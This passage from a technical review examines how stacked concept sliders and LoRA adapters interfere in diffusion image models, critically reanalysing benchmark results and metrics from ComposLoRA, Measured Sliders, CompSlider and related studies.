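*SEGA* reports that editing improved image quality. The FID between the generated faces and a collection of real portraits improved from 117.73 before editing to 59.86 afterwards. The team attributes this to semantic guidance removing odd-looking artefacts from the faces.

That explanation is plausible for original images as poor as these. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often produced flawed faces, so an edit towards "smiling" could also make a face more coherent. A newer model with fewer flaws would leave less to repair, and the same edits could make its images worse.

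Adding smiles, hats and glasses may also have lowered the FID by making the generated faces more varied and therefore closer, as a collection, to real portraits. FID also tends to be higher for small collections. The unedited set contained 250 images, while the study counted 2,342 single edits. If the team scored all the edited images together, the larger number alone would have lowered the FID.

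The result also does not separate single edits from sets of four, so it cannot show whether quality fell as the team added edits. Gandikota and colleagues give another reason to treat FID with caution. It improved when they reversed their repair slider, which made images more distorted, even though people preferred the repaired images.

### Unusual combinations of style and content

Wang and colleagues chose rare combinations, unlike faces with glasses, smiles, curls and beards, which are common in photographs. They paired seven styles, including Baroque painting, Gothic stained glass and Victorian botanical illustration, with seven subjects, including a nuclear power plant, a jazz concert and a contemporary office. The resulting 49 pairs would seldom have appeared in a model's training data.

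For each pair, the team made one image with concept algebra, one with Composable Diffusion and one by putting the style and subject in the prompt. Ten raters saw the three images in random order beside one reference image for the style and one for the content. They ranked the images by how well they matched both references, or judged all three bad.

| Raters' choice | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
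| Concept algebra | 47.6% |
| Composable Diffusion | 16.4% |
| Direct prompting | 16.2% |
| All bad | 19.8% |

Raters chose concept algebra almost three times as often as either rival. Wang and colleagues give a standard error of 2.3 percentage points for its share, which is what 490 independent ratings would produce. The ratings are not fully independent, because the ten raters judged the same 49 sets of images. If each set counted as only one observation, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the 31-point lead would still be hard to explain by chance.

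These shares measure preference and do not show how often concept algebra succeeded, since a rater could choose its image as the best of three mediocre ones. Raters also found no acceptable image in about a fifth of cases, which is a high failure rate for combining only one style with one subject. This fits the finding by Soiffer and colleagues that unfamiliar combinations are harder for a model than familiar ones.

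The study supports the idea that replacing one part of the noise prediction disturbs the content less than adding a whole new term. But it provides little evidence about stacking, because each image involved only one replacement.

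## What benchmarks of stacked public adapters show

Researchers have tested stacks of public low-rank adapters more systematically than stacks of sliders. These adapters usually add a particular person, garment or drawing style, while a slider adjusts one attribute. Users can add both to a model's weights with the same formula, so the tests show what can happen when one model combines separately trained weight changes.

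### The ComposLoRA test

*Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComposLoRA, a test with 22 adapters from Civitai, half for realistic images and half for anime. Each half has three characters and two each of clothing items, styles, backgrounds and objects. The realistic half includes Scarlett Johansson, a school uniform, a film-grain style, a library and a transparent umbrella. Every combination has one character and at most one adapter from each other category. The test uses all 480 combinations that this rule allows, which include 48 pairs, 144 triples, 192 sets of four and 96 sets of five.

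Zhong and colleagues compared three ways of combining adapters on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The prompt lists the key features of every adapter in the set, so it gets longer with each added adapter.

Merging adds every adapter's weight changes to the model at once, which is also how users combine sliders. Zhong and colleagues gave each adapter a strength of 0.8.

Switch loads one adapter at a time and moves to the next every five denoising steps. With five adapters and 100 steps, each adapter is active for 20 steps, in four separate blocks. Changing adapters at every step distorted the images, and starting with the character adapter worked best.

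Composite runs the model separately with each of the k adapters at every step and averages the guided predictions:

combined prediction = (1/k) × Σ [ε_i(no prompt) + s × (ε_i(prompt) − ε_i(no prompt))]

Here ε_i is the noise prediction with only adapter i loaded. Five adapters need ten predictions per step, compared with two for merging or Switch.

Switch and Composite run the network with at most one adapter loaded at a time, so they never sum the adapters' weight changes. This avoids the interaction terms of a merged stack, but the adapters can still affect one another through the shared image.

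Both methods also weaken each adapter. In a stack of five, Switch uses each one only a fifth of the time. With Composite, if one adapter would raise a value in the noise prediction by 0.10 and the other four would not change it, the average rises by only 0.02. Any advantage over merging could therefore come partly from a smaller overall change.

### More elements, more mistakes

Zhong and colleagues used GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to score each picture from 0 to 10. The average score fell from above 8.5 with two adapters to about 6 with five. Switch's composition score was 0.04 points higher than merging's with two adapters and 1.32 points higher with five.

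The scoring rules explain much of the overall fall. GPT-4V had to deduct three points for each missing or incorrect element and one point for each wrong feature, so a picture with more elements can lose points in more ways. A score of 8.5 for two elements is a loss of 0.75 points per element, and a score of 6 for five elements is a loss of 0.8. The score would fall almost as far without interference if each element went wrong at a constant rate.

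*MultLFG* (Roy, Suin and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4V to score composition, and included images made from the prompt alone. The last two columns below show the points lost per element.

| Realistic images | 2 elements | 3 | 4 | 5 | Lost per element, 2 | Lost per element, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 7.31 | 6.92 | 5.45 | 4.89 | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| Merging | 8.21 | 7.11 | 6.02 | 5.25 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
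| Switch | 8.62 | 7.53 | 6.92 | 6.12 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MultLFG | 8.88 | 8.02 | 7.22 | 6.32 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Merging lowered scores by about 0.9 points per element at both ends of the range. Prompt-only scores fell almost as much as merged ones, although the prompt-only images used no adapters. Image quality scores changed less. With merging, they rose from 7.92 to 8.22 on anime images and fell from 8.05 to 7.39 on realistic ones. According to this judge, larger stacks mainly led to missing or incorrect content rather than damaged images.

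### How much of the fall comes from merging

Zou, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same test in *Cached Multi-LoRA Composition for Multi-Concept Image Generation*, using two automatic metrics, ImageReward and CLIP score. The table includes their method, Cached Multi-LoRA, because its main version had the highest ImageReward with five adapters, averaged over both halves of the test.

| Images and method | ImageReward, 2 adapters | 3 | 4 | 5 | CLIP score, 2 | CLIP score, 5 |
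|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anime, merging | 0.357 | 0.211 | −0.346 | −0.590 | 35.1 | 32.6 |
| Anime, Switch | 0.424 | 0.207 | −0.184 | −0.306 | 35.3 | 34.1 |
| Anime, Cached Multi-LoRA | 0.421 | 0.244 | −0.160 | −0.324 | 35.5 | 35.4 |
| Realistic, merging | 0.922 | 0.741 | 0.145 | −0.299 | 32.3 | 32.1 |
| Realistic, Switch | 1.217 | 1.141 | 0.864 | 0.554 | 35.5 | 32.8 |
| Realistic, Cached Multi-LoRA | 1.216 | 1.156 | 1.051 | 0.697 | 35.3 | 33.3 |

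On anime images, ImageReward fell by 0.95 with merging and by 0.75 with Cached Multi-LoRA, which does not sum the weights, so avoiding the sum removed about a fifth of the fall. On realistic images, it fell by 1.22 with merging and by 0.52 with Cached Multi-LoRA, so avoiding the sum removed more than half of the fall. The CLIP score did not show the same pattern, since it hardly changed for merged realistic images.

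Zou and colleagues also give CLIP scores for the prompt alone, without adapters, averaged over both halves. As the number of elements rose from two to five, these scores fell from 35.0 to 33.8, while the scores for merging fell from 33.7 to 32.4. By this measure, merging made images worse at every stack size, but most of the decline with size also occurred without adapters.

The two teams may have meant different things by "merging". At a strength of 0.8 each, five adapters have a total strength of 4.0, far above the 1.5 or so that the Civitai author found workable. Zou and colleagues describe merging with weights that add up to 1, and they set the adapter scale to 1.4. If both settings applied, each adapter had a strength of 0.70 in a pair but only 0.28 in a set of five. With strengths of 0.8 each, a stack can fail because the total change is too large. With weights that add up to 1, it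 can fail because each adapter is too weak. Neither test varied the strengths to check these explanations.

### Checking the automatic scores

Two graduate students rated 120 of Zhong and colleagues' images from 1 to 5. Both new methods beat merging clearly.

| Method | Composition | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 3.14 | 2.94 |
| Switch | 3.91 | 4.15 |
| Composite | 3.78 | 4.35 |

GPT-4V's scores had a correlation of about 0.45 with these ratings, while CLIP score's correlation was −0.006 for composition and 0.083 for image quality. GPT-4V's scores also depended on the order of the images. Switch beat merging on composition in 60% of comparisons when the merged image came first, but in 51% when it came second. Zhong and colleagues averaged their results over both orders.

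Other automatic judges also leave it unclear whether merging made the images less attractive. MiniCPM-V, the language model that Zou and colleagues used, gave merged images 7.58 for aesthetic quality and prompt-only images 8.13. In Roy and colleagues' test, however, GPT-4V preferred the merged images at every stack size. The human ratings do show that Switch and Composite did better than merging.

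Tsoumplekas, Bounareli and Argyriou (2026), in *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting*, repeated the realistic half of the test without plain merging. They cut each element out of the generated picture and compared it with real photographs of the same thing. As Switch went from two adapters to five, DINO similarity to the photographs fell from 53.8 to 47.5, while CLIP score rose from 34.9 to 37.5. Judged by CLIP score alone, larger stacks would appear to work better.

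Their face measurements come closest to a direct test of interference, because they include images made with the character adapter alone. These images had a similarity of 55.1 to photographs of the person, as measured by a face-recognition network. With Switch, similarity fell to 51.8 with one other adapter and 50.9 with four others, so most of the loss came with the second adapter. Switch also halves the character adapter's active time in a pair, which could explain that loss without any interference, but cutting the active time further to a fifth lowered similarity by only another 0.9.

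### Changing which adapter leads

Zou and colleagues propose that adapters conflict because they change different kinds of detail at different times. They measured how much each adapter changed an image's fine detail during denoising. Style and character adapters changed it most, especially early on, and background adapters changed it least.

Cached Multi-LoRA uses this ranking to choose which adapter gets extra weight at each step. In the early stages, it rotates among the adapters that change fine detail most, and later it switches to the one that changes detail least. The extra weight shrinks over time. The other adapters contribute mainly through stored results from earlier steps, which the program refreshes every second or third step. With five adapters, this method takes about a third as much computation as Composite.

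The evidence for the explanation is mixed. When Zou and colleagues added their ordering to Switch without the rest of the method, average ImageReward fell at every stack size (from 0.124 to 0.052 with five adapters), though CLIP score rose slightly for two to four adapters. In a later test by Tsoumplekas and colleagues, Cached Multi-LoRA scored below ordinary Switch on all four average measures. Sixteen people comparing five methods chose its images 7.6% of the time and those from Switch 13.8%. Their most frequent choice, at 47.3%, was a version of Switch that gives more steps to adapters whose words matter more to the prompt and reserves the last five steps for the character.

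MultLFG also separates coarse structure from fine detail, but it adjusts the weights at every step. It splits each adapter's prediction into four frequency bands and measures how much each adapter has changed the image in each band since the previous step. The adapters that changed a band most get the most weight in that band. Roy and colleagues found that coarse structure dominates early and detail grows later, which seems to suggest the opposite schedule from Cached Multi-LoRA. Both observations could be correct, because one team measured changes in detail and the other measured detail's share of the image.

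MultLFG had the best composition scores in Roy and colleagues' tests, but it took 230 seconds to generate an image with five adapters, compared with 24 seconds for merging. The comparison behind its lead in CLIP score on realistic images may be uneven, because most of the competing scores listed as realistic match Zou and colleagues' averages over realistic and anime images.

### Giving each adapter its own region

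ComposLoRA includes no prompts with two characters or two objects. *CLoRA* (Meral, Simsar and colleagues, 2024) tested this harder case with pairs such as a particular cat and a particular dog. Merging the adapters often produced two cats, or a cat with some of the dog's features. The paper traced these mistakes to cross-attention, where both adapters responded to the same part of the picture.

CLoRA computes attention maps for each subject from several versions of the prompt. It then adjusts the noisy image so that maps for the same subject become more alike and maps for different subjects overlap less. It turns the maps into masks and uses each adapter's output only inside its own mask.

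The table gives DINO similarity to images made with each adapter alone, together with ratings from 50 people on a scale of 1 to 5. The first column gives the score for whichever subject the method reproduced less well, so a missing subject lowers it.

| Method | Similarity, weaker subject | Similarity, average | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.376 | 0.472 | 2.00 |
| Switch | 0.307 | 0.395 | 1.98 |
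| Composite | 0.288 | 0.379 | 2.11 |
| CLoRA | 0.447 | 0.554 | 3.32 |

Switch and Composite did no better than merging here and scored lower on DINO similarity. Their success on ComposLoRA may therefore depend on its categories being compatible. Applying adapters at different denoising steps does not determine which part of the image each one should control.

Zhang, Zhao and Gao (2026), in *MultiCompose*, separate the subjects more strictly. They use SDXL with weight changes they trained themselves instead of public adapters. The unmodified model lays out the scene in the first 10 of 50 steps, and then other networks locate each subject and draw a mask around it. In the remaining steps, the program runs each subject's weights with a prompt for that subject alone. It combines the noise predictions using the masks, which divide the whole image among the subjects. Each change therefore has its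 own region, which resembles the condition under which Bradley and colleagues proved that adding scores works.

Removing the rule that masks must not overlap raised the paper's measure of misplaced, confused or missing attributes from 0.392 to 0.505. Using one shared prompt for all the subjects, with the masks in place, raised it to 0.605. Separate regions and separate descriptions therefore both helped. When the team removed the initial layout stage, the output showed only one subject, but its CLIP score for matching the prompt rose slightly.

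### Twenty adapters on a newer model

*MORE* (Xia, 2026) tested subject adapters on FLUX.1-dev. The adapters came from pools of 10 or 20, but each image was meant to show only two or three subjects. An image passed if it was not a split-screen collage and a detector found every requested type of object in it. The table gives the results for pairs from the pool of 10, with 120 images per method.

| Method | Both subjects present |
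|---|---|
| No adapters | 26.7% |
| Two adapters, merged | 1.7% |
| Two adapters, Switch | 12.5% |
| Two adapters, Composite | 10.8% |
| All ten adapters, MORE | 94.2% |

Merging just two adapters at full strength was much worse than using none. The test was demanding because all the adapters had been trained to respond to the same made-up word, so each one also responded strongly to prompts for other subjects. When Xia measured the adapters' outputs on the words for one subject, the combined output of the nine others typically had 7.9 times the energy (squared size) of that subject's own adapter. With 19 others, the ratio was 17.0, so each unwanted adapter contributed almost as much as the right one.

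MORE first fits a single compact adapter that reproduces, as closely as possible, what each original adapter does on its own subject's prompts. During the first 30% of denoising, it limits each requested subject's part to a region the user specifies. It also strengthens the attention between that region and the words for its subject. With 20 adapters in the pool, 78.3% of images contained both subjects, and with three subjects from the pool of 10, 69.2% contained all three. When the program found the regions itself, the rates for pairs fell to 70.0% and 55.0%.

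The attention change alone raised the success rate to 78.3% with no adapters loaded, so much of the difficulty was in getting FLUX to draw two subjects at all. But adding the original weights together also hurt the results. In Xia's test with MORE's full region controls, the two original adapters produced both subjects in only 59.2% of images, compared with 94.2% for the fitted adapter.

### What applies to sliders

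Merging adapters and stacking sliders both add separately trained weight changes, and these tests show that this can fail with as few as two. The tests do not set a limit for sliders, because a subject adapter has to reproduce a whole face or object, while a slider adjusts one thing about something the model can already draw. Xia's adapters also had rank 32, compared with rank 4 in many sliders. Sliders trained on opposing prompts may also overlap less than subject adapters do.

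Most slider stacks do not involve subjects competing for space in the picture. Age and smile, for example, are meant to affect the same face, so regional masks would not help. Switching between sliders would need no extra predictions, but with ten sliders and 50 steps, each would be active for only five. Users might have to raise the strengths to compensate, which could bring back the distortion that switching is meant to avoid.

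ComposLoRA results could understate or overstate how well sliders combine. They could understate it because the benchmark's adapters make large changes, and overstate it because its categories rarely compete, whereas several sliders in a facial stack might all alter the mouth. The benchmark also keeps every adapter at a fixed strength and has no graded attributes, so it cannot show whether a slider still changes its attribute smoothly when others are active. Testing that requires measuring each attribute at several slider strengths, as researchers have done for pairs and triples of sliders.

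## What controlled measurements show about pairs and triples of sliders

*Measured Sliders* reports the most detailed test of this kind. It trained five sliders for SDXL, adjusted them to comparable strengths, and measured every pair and triple. The sliders control brightness, saturation, warmth, contrast and tint, which a program can calculate from an image's pixels without a human rater or a language model.

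### Measuring the image directly

Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value (R, G and B). Their weighted sum, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, approximates how bright the pixel looks.

| Attribute | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Brightness | Average Y, combined with the share of pixels where Y is above 0.2 |
| Saturation | Average of (largest colour value − smallest) / largest |
| Warmth | Average of R − B |
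| Contrast | Standard deviation of Y |
| Tint | Average of (R + B)/2 − G |

These numbers have different scales, so the team divides each by the gap between its 5th and 95th percentiles in a set of ordinary generated images. An effect of 0.5 therefore means half the attribute's usual range.

The attributes are not fully independent even by definition, so a slider that changes only brightness must do more than add the same amount to every color value or multiply them all by the same factor. If a pixel has red at 0.4, green at 0.3 and blue at 0.2, adding 0.1 to all three values makes it brighter but lowers its saturation from 0.5 to 0.4. Multiplying the original values by 1.25 also makes it brighter and keeps the saturation at 0.5, but it raises the warmth from 0.2 to 0.25. Doing so across the whole picture raises contrast by a quarter.

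### Moving one attribute and holding the rest still

Each training update activates one slider at a random strength, in a random direction, and measures how all five attributes change. The main part of the training loss is

loss = Σ_j [(change in attribute j − requested change in j) / ν_j]²

where ν_j puts the attributes on a similar scale. The requested change is zero for every attribute except the slider's own. For example, if the program asks for 0.30 more brightness and gets 0.25, along with 0.10 of unwanted saturation, the loss with every ν_j at 1 is 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125. Most of that comes from the side effect. In a separate comparison on SDXL, the zero targets cut the largest side effect by 53% and raised selectivity from 1.83 to 4.34.

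Decoding a full image at every update would be slow, so training uses a rough preview that a fixed formula computes from the model's compressed image. The preview's error limits which attributes the method can learn. The team predicted that a sharpness slider would fail because the preview's typical error was larger than the natural range of sharpness. The slider they trained did tend to move sharpness the wrong way.

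The sliders may also cause unwanted changes that these measurements miss. The SDXL sliders have an extra loss term that ties each one to a pair of opposing text prompts. Removing this term made the effects larger but lowered average DINO similarity from 0.875 to 0.783, which suggests that the sliders reached their targets by altering the scene.

The table gives the selectivity of each slider when it is the only one active, along with three rival methods.

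| Method | Brightness | Saturation | Warmth | Contrast | Tint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 0.47 | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Text Slider | 1.81 | 0.99 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| FreeSliders | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 0.86 | 2.14 | 1.50 |
| Measured Sliders | 4.62 | 0.97 | 1.79 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 2.59 |

The new method's saturation slider did worse than its average. It scored 0.97, meaning that it changed some other attribute slightly more than it changed saturation, and both Concept Sliders and FreeSliders scored higher. Saturation may be hard to isolate because strengthening the colours of a warm scene also makes it warmer. As in the light-direction test, the new method has an advantage because it was trained on the measurements used to score it.

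### Making strengths comparable

When the team applied the same raw strength to every slider, using one common coefficient scaled using the preview, the strongest slider's effect was 63.2 times the weakest's. If the weakest moved its attribute by 0.02 natural ranges, the strongest would move its own by about 1.26. Someone who stacked the two might conclude that the stronger slider had suppressed the weaker one, although the weaker one would have been almost invisible alone.

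To calibrate a slider, the program tries increasing strengths on four scenes and averages the measured change. It then finds the lowest strength at which the change reaches 0.6 natural ranges. For example, if strengths of 2 and 3 produce changes of 0.5 and 0.7, it chooses 2.5. That strength becomes the end of the slider, which runs from −1 to 1. On scenes outside the calibration set, this reduced the ratio between the strongest and weakest sliders from 63.2 to 2.2.

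Some of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between scenes, because each slider has one setting for all of them. The procedure also tests only positive strengths and assumes the same number works for negative ones.

*UniSlider* addresses uneven change along a single slider, where stretches with no visible effect can precede sudden jumps. Like the calibration in FreeSliders, it respaces the slider's settings, but separately for each edit. This works only if the edit keeps progressing as strength rises, because respacing cannot fix a slider that partly undoes its own change. The paper also reports that a low-rank adapter could respond almost evenly on a few training edits but became less even as the number of edits grew, which is another reason to doubt that one fixed setting can suit every picture.

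### All ten pairs and all ten triples

The composition test uses six scenes held out from training and calibration, with two random seeds each. Every slider in a stack can go up or down, so a pair has four sign patterns and a triple has eight. The test includes 480 images of pairs and 960 of triples. Training never activated two sliders together.

| Measurement | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Every requested attribute moved the right way | 96.7% | 86.1% |
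| 95% confidence interval | 93.8–99.4% | 80.3–92.0% |
| Weakest requested effect, in natural ranges | 0.356 | 0.240 |
| Additivity error, in natural ranges | 0.065 | 0.116 |
| Change in attributes whose sliders were off | 0.349 | 0.406 |
| DINO similarity | 0.878 | 0.822 |
| Passed the strict test | 45.2% | 15.1% |

Testing every sign pattern matters because a side effect that helps in one pattern can hurt in another. Suppose a warmth slider changes warmth by 0.3 in either direction, and turning up a brightness slider raises warmth by 0.4 as a side effect. With both turned up, warmth rises by 0.7 and the combination seems to work. With brightness up and warmth down, the picture gets warmer by 0.1 even though the user asked for a cooler one. A gallery of only the first pattern wouldn't reveal this problem. An overall quality score might not either, because the unwanted warm picture may still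 look good.

The additivity error is the gap between the sliders' combined effect and the sum of their separate effects, and it helps identify the cause of a failure. In the example it would be zero, because the failure comes entirely from the brightness slider's entanglement with warmth. Readers can't tell whether a failure comes from a single slider or from the combination if they see only a gallery of finished stacks, such as the one behind the fifty-slider claim. They also need images of each slider alone.

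Moving in the right direction is a lenient standard. A tiny change counts, and random movement would get every direction right in 25% of pairs and 12.5% of triples. The strict test requires five things:

- every requested attribute moves in the right direction
- each requested effect is at least 0.2 natural ranges
- each effect is within 0.25 of its target
- attributes whose sliders are off change by no more than 0.5
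- DINO similarity is at least 0.8.

Fewer than half of the pairs and about one in seven triples passed. *Measured Sliders* does not break down the failures by condition, but the averages for triples are close to several of the limits. The weakest requested effect in triples averaged only 0.04 above its minimum, and DINO similarity averaged only 0.022 above its own, so many individual images must have fallen short. Somewhat looser thresholds could therefore raise the pass rate considerably.

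Even the strict test is lenient in that it allows an unrequested attribute to change by 0.5 while a requested one changes by only 0.2. On average, attributes with inactive sliders changed almost as much as the requested attribute that changed least in pairs, and about 1.7 times as much in triples.

### Why the third slider costs more

If sliders failed independently, the 96.7% success rate for pairs would imply a success rate of 98.3% for each slider and about 95% (0.983³) for triples. Triples actually succeeded 86.1% of the time, so they failed almost three times as often as predicted. This estimate is uncertain because the low end of the interval for pairs, 93.8%, would predict 90.8% for triples, which is within the interval for triples.

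A count that does not assume independence also suggests that the third slider adds new failures. The reported rates correspond to 16 failed pairs and 133 failed triples. Each pair is part of six triples, because there are three possible third sliders and each can go up or down, so at most 96 triples can contain a failed pair. If the sliders had the same strengths in both tests, at least 37 triples failed even though all three of their pairs worked.

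These failures could occur even if the sliders' effects were additive. For example, a warmth slider might raise warmth by 0.5, while brightness and contrast sliders each lower it by 0.3. Combining the warmth slider with either of the others would still raise warmth by 0.2, but using all three would lower it by 0.1.

The effects did not add exactly, however, and the additivity error rose from 0.065 natural ranges for pairs to 0.116 for triples. A triple has three pairwise interaction terms, while a pair has one. If those terms were similar in size and had random signs, the error would grow by a factor of √3, to 0.113. The measured error is therefore consistent with pairwise interactions that partly cancel, though two data points cannot establish the pattern. If the pattern held for larger stacks at the same strengths, the error would be about 0.44 natural ranges for ten sliders and 2.3 for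 fifty. Weaker settings would reduce it quickly.

The fall in the weakest effect, from 0.356 to 0.240, is harder to interpret. The lowest of three numbers tends to be lower than the lowest of two, so some of this fall would occur without any interference.

These results come from six scenes, so the 1,440 images repeatedly show the same few subjects. Clustering by scene makes the confidence intervals wide. The attributes are also unusually simple. Photo-editing software can adjust all five by formula, without a neural network, but no comparable formula exists for age or a smile, which change the shape of a face.

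The training also favoured combining the sliders, because each one learned to leave the other four attributes unchanged. Sliders from different makers would not have been trained this way. The team tested rival methods only one slider at a time, so the results do not show whether Measured Sliders combine better than Concept Sliders or FreeSliders, although the higher average selectivity of Measured Sliders gives some reason to expect it.

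### Edits to separate objects

*Wizmos* (Zhao, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer stacking comparison that includes Concept Sliders and uses attributes that are less photographic, namely size, hue and cartoon style. Its own controls, called wizmos, each add a learned change to the model's internal representation of one word in the prompt, such as "car", so that the edit applies mainly to that object. The tests either made two edits to one object or gave each of two or three objects its own edit.

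A vision-language model judged whether the edited image showed each intended change more than the original did, where a score of 0.5 is chance. To measure leakage, it checked for changes meant for a different object. The leakage score is 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the probability that the model picks the edited image, so scores range from 0 for no detectable leak to 1 for an unmistakable one. The table includes Dual-Process, a method that trains adapters using feedback from a vision-language model.

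| Method | One object, two edits: intended | Two objects: intended | Two objects: leakage | Three objects: intended | Three objects: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Dual-Process | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Wizmos | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

Dual-Process leaked little mainly because it did little, since its intended edits were barely detectable.

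Adding a third object and edit hardly changed the scores, whereas adding a third slider in *Measured Sliders* clearly worsened the results. This is probably because each edit in the first test had its own object, while brightness, warmth and contrast all act on the whole picture. That explanation fits the theoretical result that directions combine best when they control separate regions, but the two tests also differed in their models, attributes and judges.

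Much of the leakage was present before any stacking. Zhao and colleagues also applied a single edit to one of two objects, using either a wizmo or a low-rank adapter with the same training signal. The two methods made the intended edit about equally well (0.86 and 0.88), but leakage was 0.25 for the wizmo and 0.77 for the adapter. In one example, the adapter changed both a blouse and the other garment in the picture, whichever one the user had selected. An adapter changes the weights for the whole image, so nothing in it identifies the selected object.

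### When two concepts take hold

Interference can also depend on timing. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) measured how late in denoising a model can still add a concept. They started with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and at a chosen step switched to one that included the concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then checked whether the finished image showed the concept. Repeating this for every step and 100 seeds gave a curve of success against switching time. They discarded seeds that produced the concept even with the neutral prompt, because those successes could not be credited to the switch.

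Across five image models, style, weather, season and time of day generally had to be added early in denoising. Age and gender could be added around the middle, and accessories even later. On SDXL, adding an accessory worked half the time when the switch came 59% of the way through denoising. The success rate for changing the style of a picture of a bowl of fruit had fallen to about zero by the halfway point. Unusual combinations also needed an earlier switch. For example, hospital scrubs had to be added sooner in a street scene than in a hospital.

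For pairs, the team used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared each concept's curve when it entered alone with its curve when both concepts entered together. In four of the five pairs they show, including a coat with snowy weather and "female" with "Asian", the combined-prompt curves stayed close to the single-prompt curves. The exception was "female" with "sketch", where both concepts could enter noticeably later together than either could alone.

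The interference helped in this case, so a test that looks only for lost attributes would miss it. Without the single-concept curves, an observer also could not tell whether an attribute was missing because the other concept suppressed it or because it was introduced too late.

The evidence covers few pairs and can show only fairly large effects, because with 100 seeds a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Each curve also tracks only one concept, so the curves don't show how often two concepts appear together. If each concept appears in 70% of images, both could appear in anywhere from 40% to 70%. *Measured Sliders* avoids this ambiguity by checking every requested attribute in the same image.

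The concepts in the timing study came from prompts, which the text encoder processes together, so the pairs might behave differently as sliders. Still, the timing differences suggest a problem with starting every slider in a stack at the same step. A start late enough to protect the composition may work for a glasses slider but leave a style or weather slider with little effect. Measuring each slider alone at the same starting step would show whether it is weak in a stack because of the other sliders or because of the late start.

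## What methods trained to reduce interference reveal about its causes

Several teams have proposed a cause of interference, meaning the effects that stacked sliders have on one another, and designed a training method to remove it. If removing the suspected cause reduces interference and nothing else changes, that cause contributed. But other things usually do change, and most of the tests measure entanglement, the side effects of moving one slider, instead of interference.

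### Correlated attributes in the training data

Some combinations of attributes are much more common in photographs than others, and Zhu and colleagues argue that models learn and reproduce these patterns. For example, if people of different ages smile to different degrees in the training images, changing a person's age may also change the smile. Their method, CompSlider, presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025, trains 16 sliders together, including on combinations that the photographs lack. The sliders control age, smile, three other emotions, five hair colours, beard, two head angles, tone, drawing style and scene complexity.

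CompSlider works with an image model that accepts a prompt and the CLIP embedding of a reference picture. The user sets 16 attributes to values between 0 and 1, and CompSlider generates an embedding of 1,024 numbers to replace the reference picture's embedding. During training, classifiers rate each real picture on all 16 attributes, and CompSlider learns to produce the picture's embedding from its ratings and caption. The diffusion loss used for this part of the training also teaches CompSlider the correlations in the pictures.

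The disentanglement loss adds a second set of slider values, chosen at random. No picture exists for this set, so the program cannot check the result against a correct answer. Instead, CompSlider generates one embedding from the real values v and another from the random values v*. A small classifier then estimates how far apart the two sets are on each attribute:

Δv_i = v_i − v*_i

If the real picture has a smile value of 0.8 and the random set has 0.3, the classifier should choose whichever of its 20 ranges contains the difference, 0.5. CompSlider and the classifier train together, so CompSlider learns to make every attribute recognisable in its embeddings, even in unusual combinations.

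The structure loss is the squared distance between the two embeddings. It applies only when the slider values differ by at most 0.1, and it discourages the network from drawing a different person when a slider moves slightly.

Zhu and colleagues tested sliders for age and four emotions with 300 prompts and five settings per slider, which gave 7,500 images per method. They moved one slider at a time and scored the faces with DeepFace, a face-analysis program they had not used in training. The entanglement score is the share of cases in which the score for another attribute changed.

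| Method | Entanglement | Same person recognised | Range of the target attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 27.2% | 83.2% | 54.4% |
| Prompt Sliders | 24.3% | 80.2% | 46.3% |
| CompSlider, diffusion loss only | 36.7% | 63.2% | 42.1% |
| CompSlider, with disentanglement loss | 19.9% | 49.3% | 63.3% |
| CompSlider, with both extra losses | 14.0% | 91.0% | 59.0% |

The score's definition does not specify how large a change has to be to count. This matters because DeepFace's emotion scores add up to 100%, so a broader smile must lower the total for the other emotions even if the slider works perfectly. The methods also used different image models, which could explain some of CompSlider's lead over the older sliders.

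The three versions of CompSlider give a fairer comparison. With the diffusion loss alone, entanglement was 36.7%, so training the sliders together was not enough to separate them. The disentanglement loss produced about three-quarters of the total improvement, which supports the idea that correlated data is a cause. However, this loss both introduces unfamiliar combinations and rewards the network for making each attribute recognisable. Training the classifier on pairs of real combinations would show how much the reward achieves without the unfamiliar combinations.

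With the disentanglement loss, the sliders disturbed one another's attributes less but changed the face more, so DeepFace was less likely to recognise the same person across slider settings. The entanglement score did not reflect this change. The structure loss fixed the problem, although a stronger version can make the sliders less useful. When the team applied it to differences of up to 0.5, recognition rose to 96.4%, but the range of the target attribute fell to 25.5%.

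### Whether the order of sliders matters

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the weakness of earlier sliders with an example in which order seems to matter. Applying "smile" before "age" gives a young person with a closed smile, while applying "age" first gives an open smile, even though the smile setting is the same.

Adding the sliders' weights gives the same sum in either order, so this difference must come from something else that changed between the two sequences.

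The second slider may have edited the output of the first. Suppose the smile slider opens the mouth by 4 units, and the age slider halves any existing opening. If the mouth starts closed, applying smile and then age opens it by 4 / 2 = 2 units, while applying age and then smile opens it by 0 / 2 + 4 = 4 units. *UniSlider* combines edits sequentially in this way. In its example, a local edit to a blue car and a style change to the whole scene remain largely independent, but the example shows only one order.

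The sliders could also have started at different denoising steps. Gandikota and colleagues found that a slider has a larger effect when it starts earlier, so the one that started first would have more influence on the face.

Third, the order may not have been the cause. In their main text, Zhu and colleagues say that the smile varies with the age setting. If the two sequences showed the smile at different ages, the example would demonstrate an interaction between age and smile, which can occur regardless of the order.

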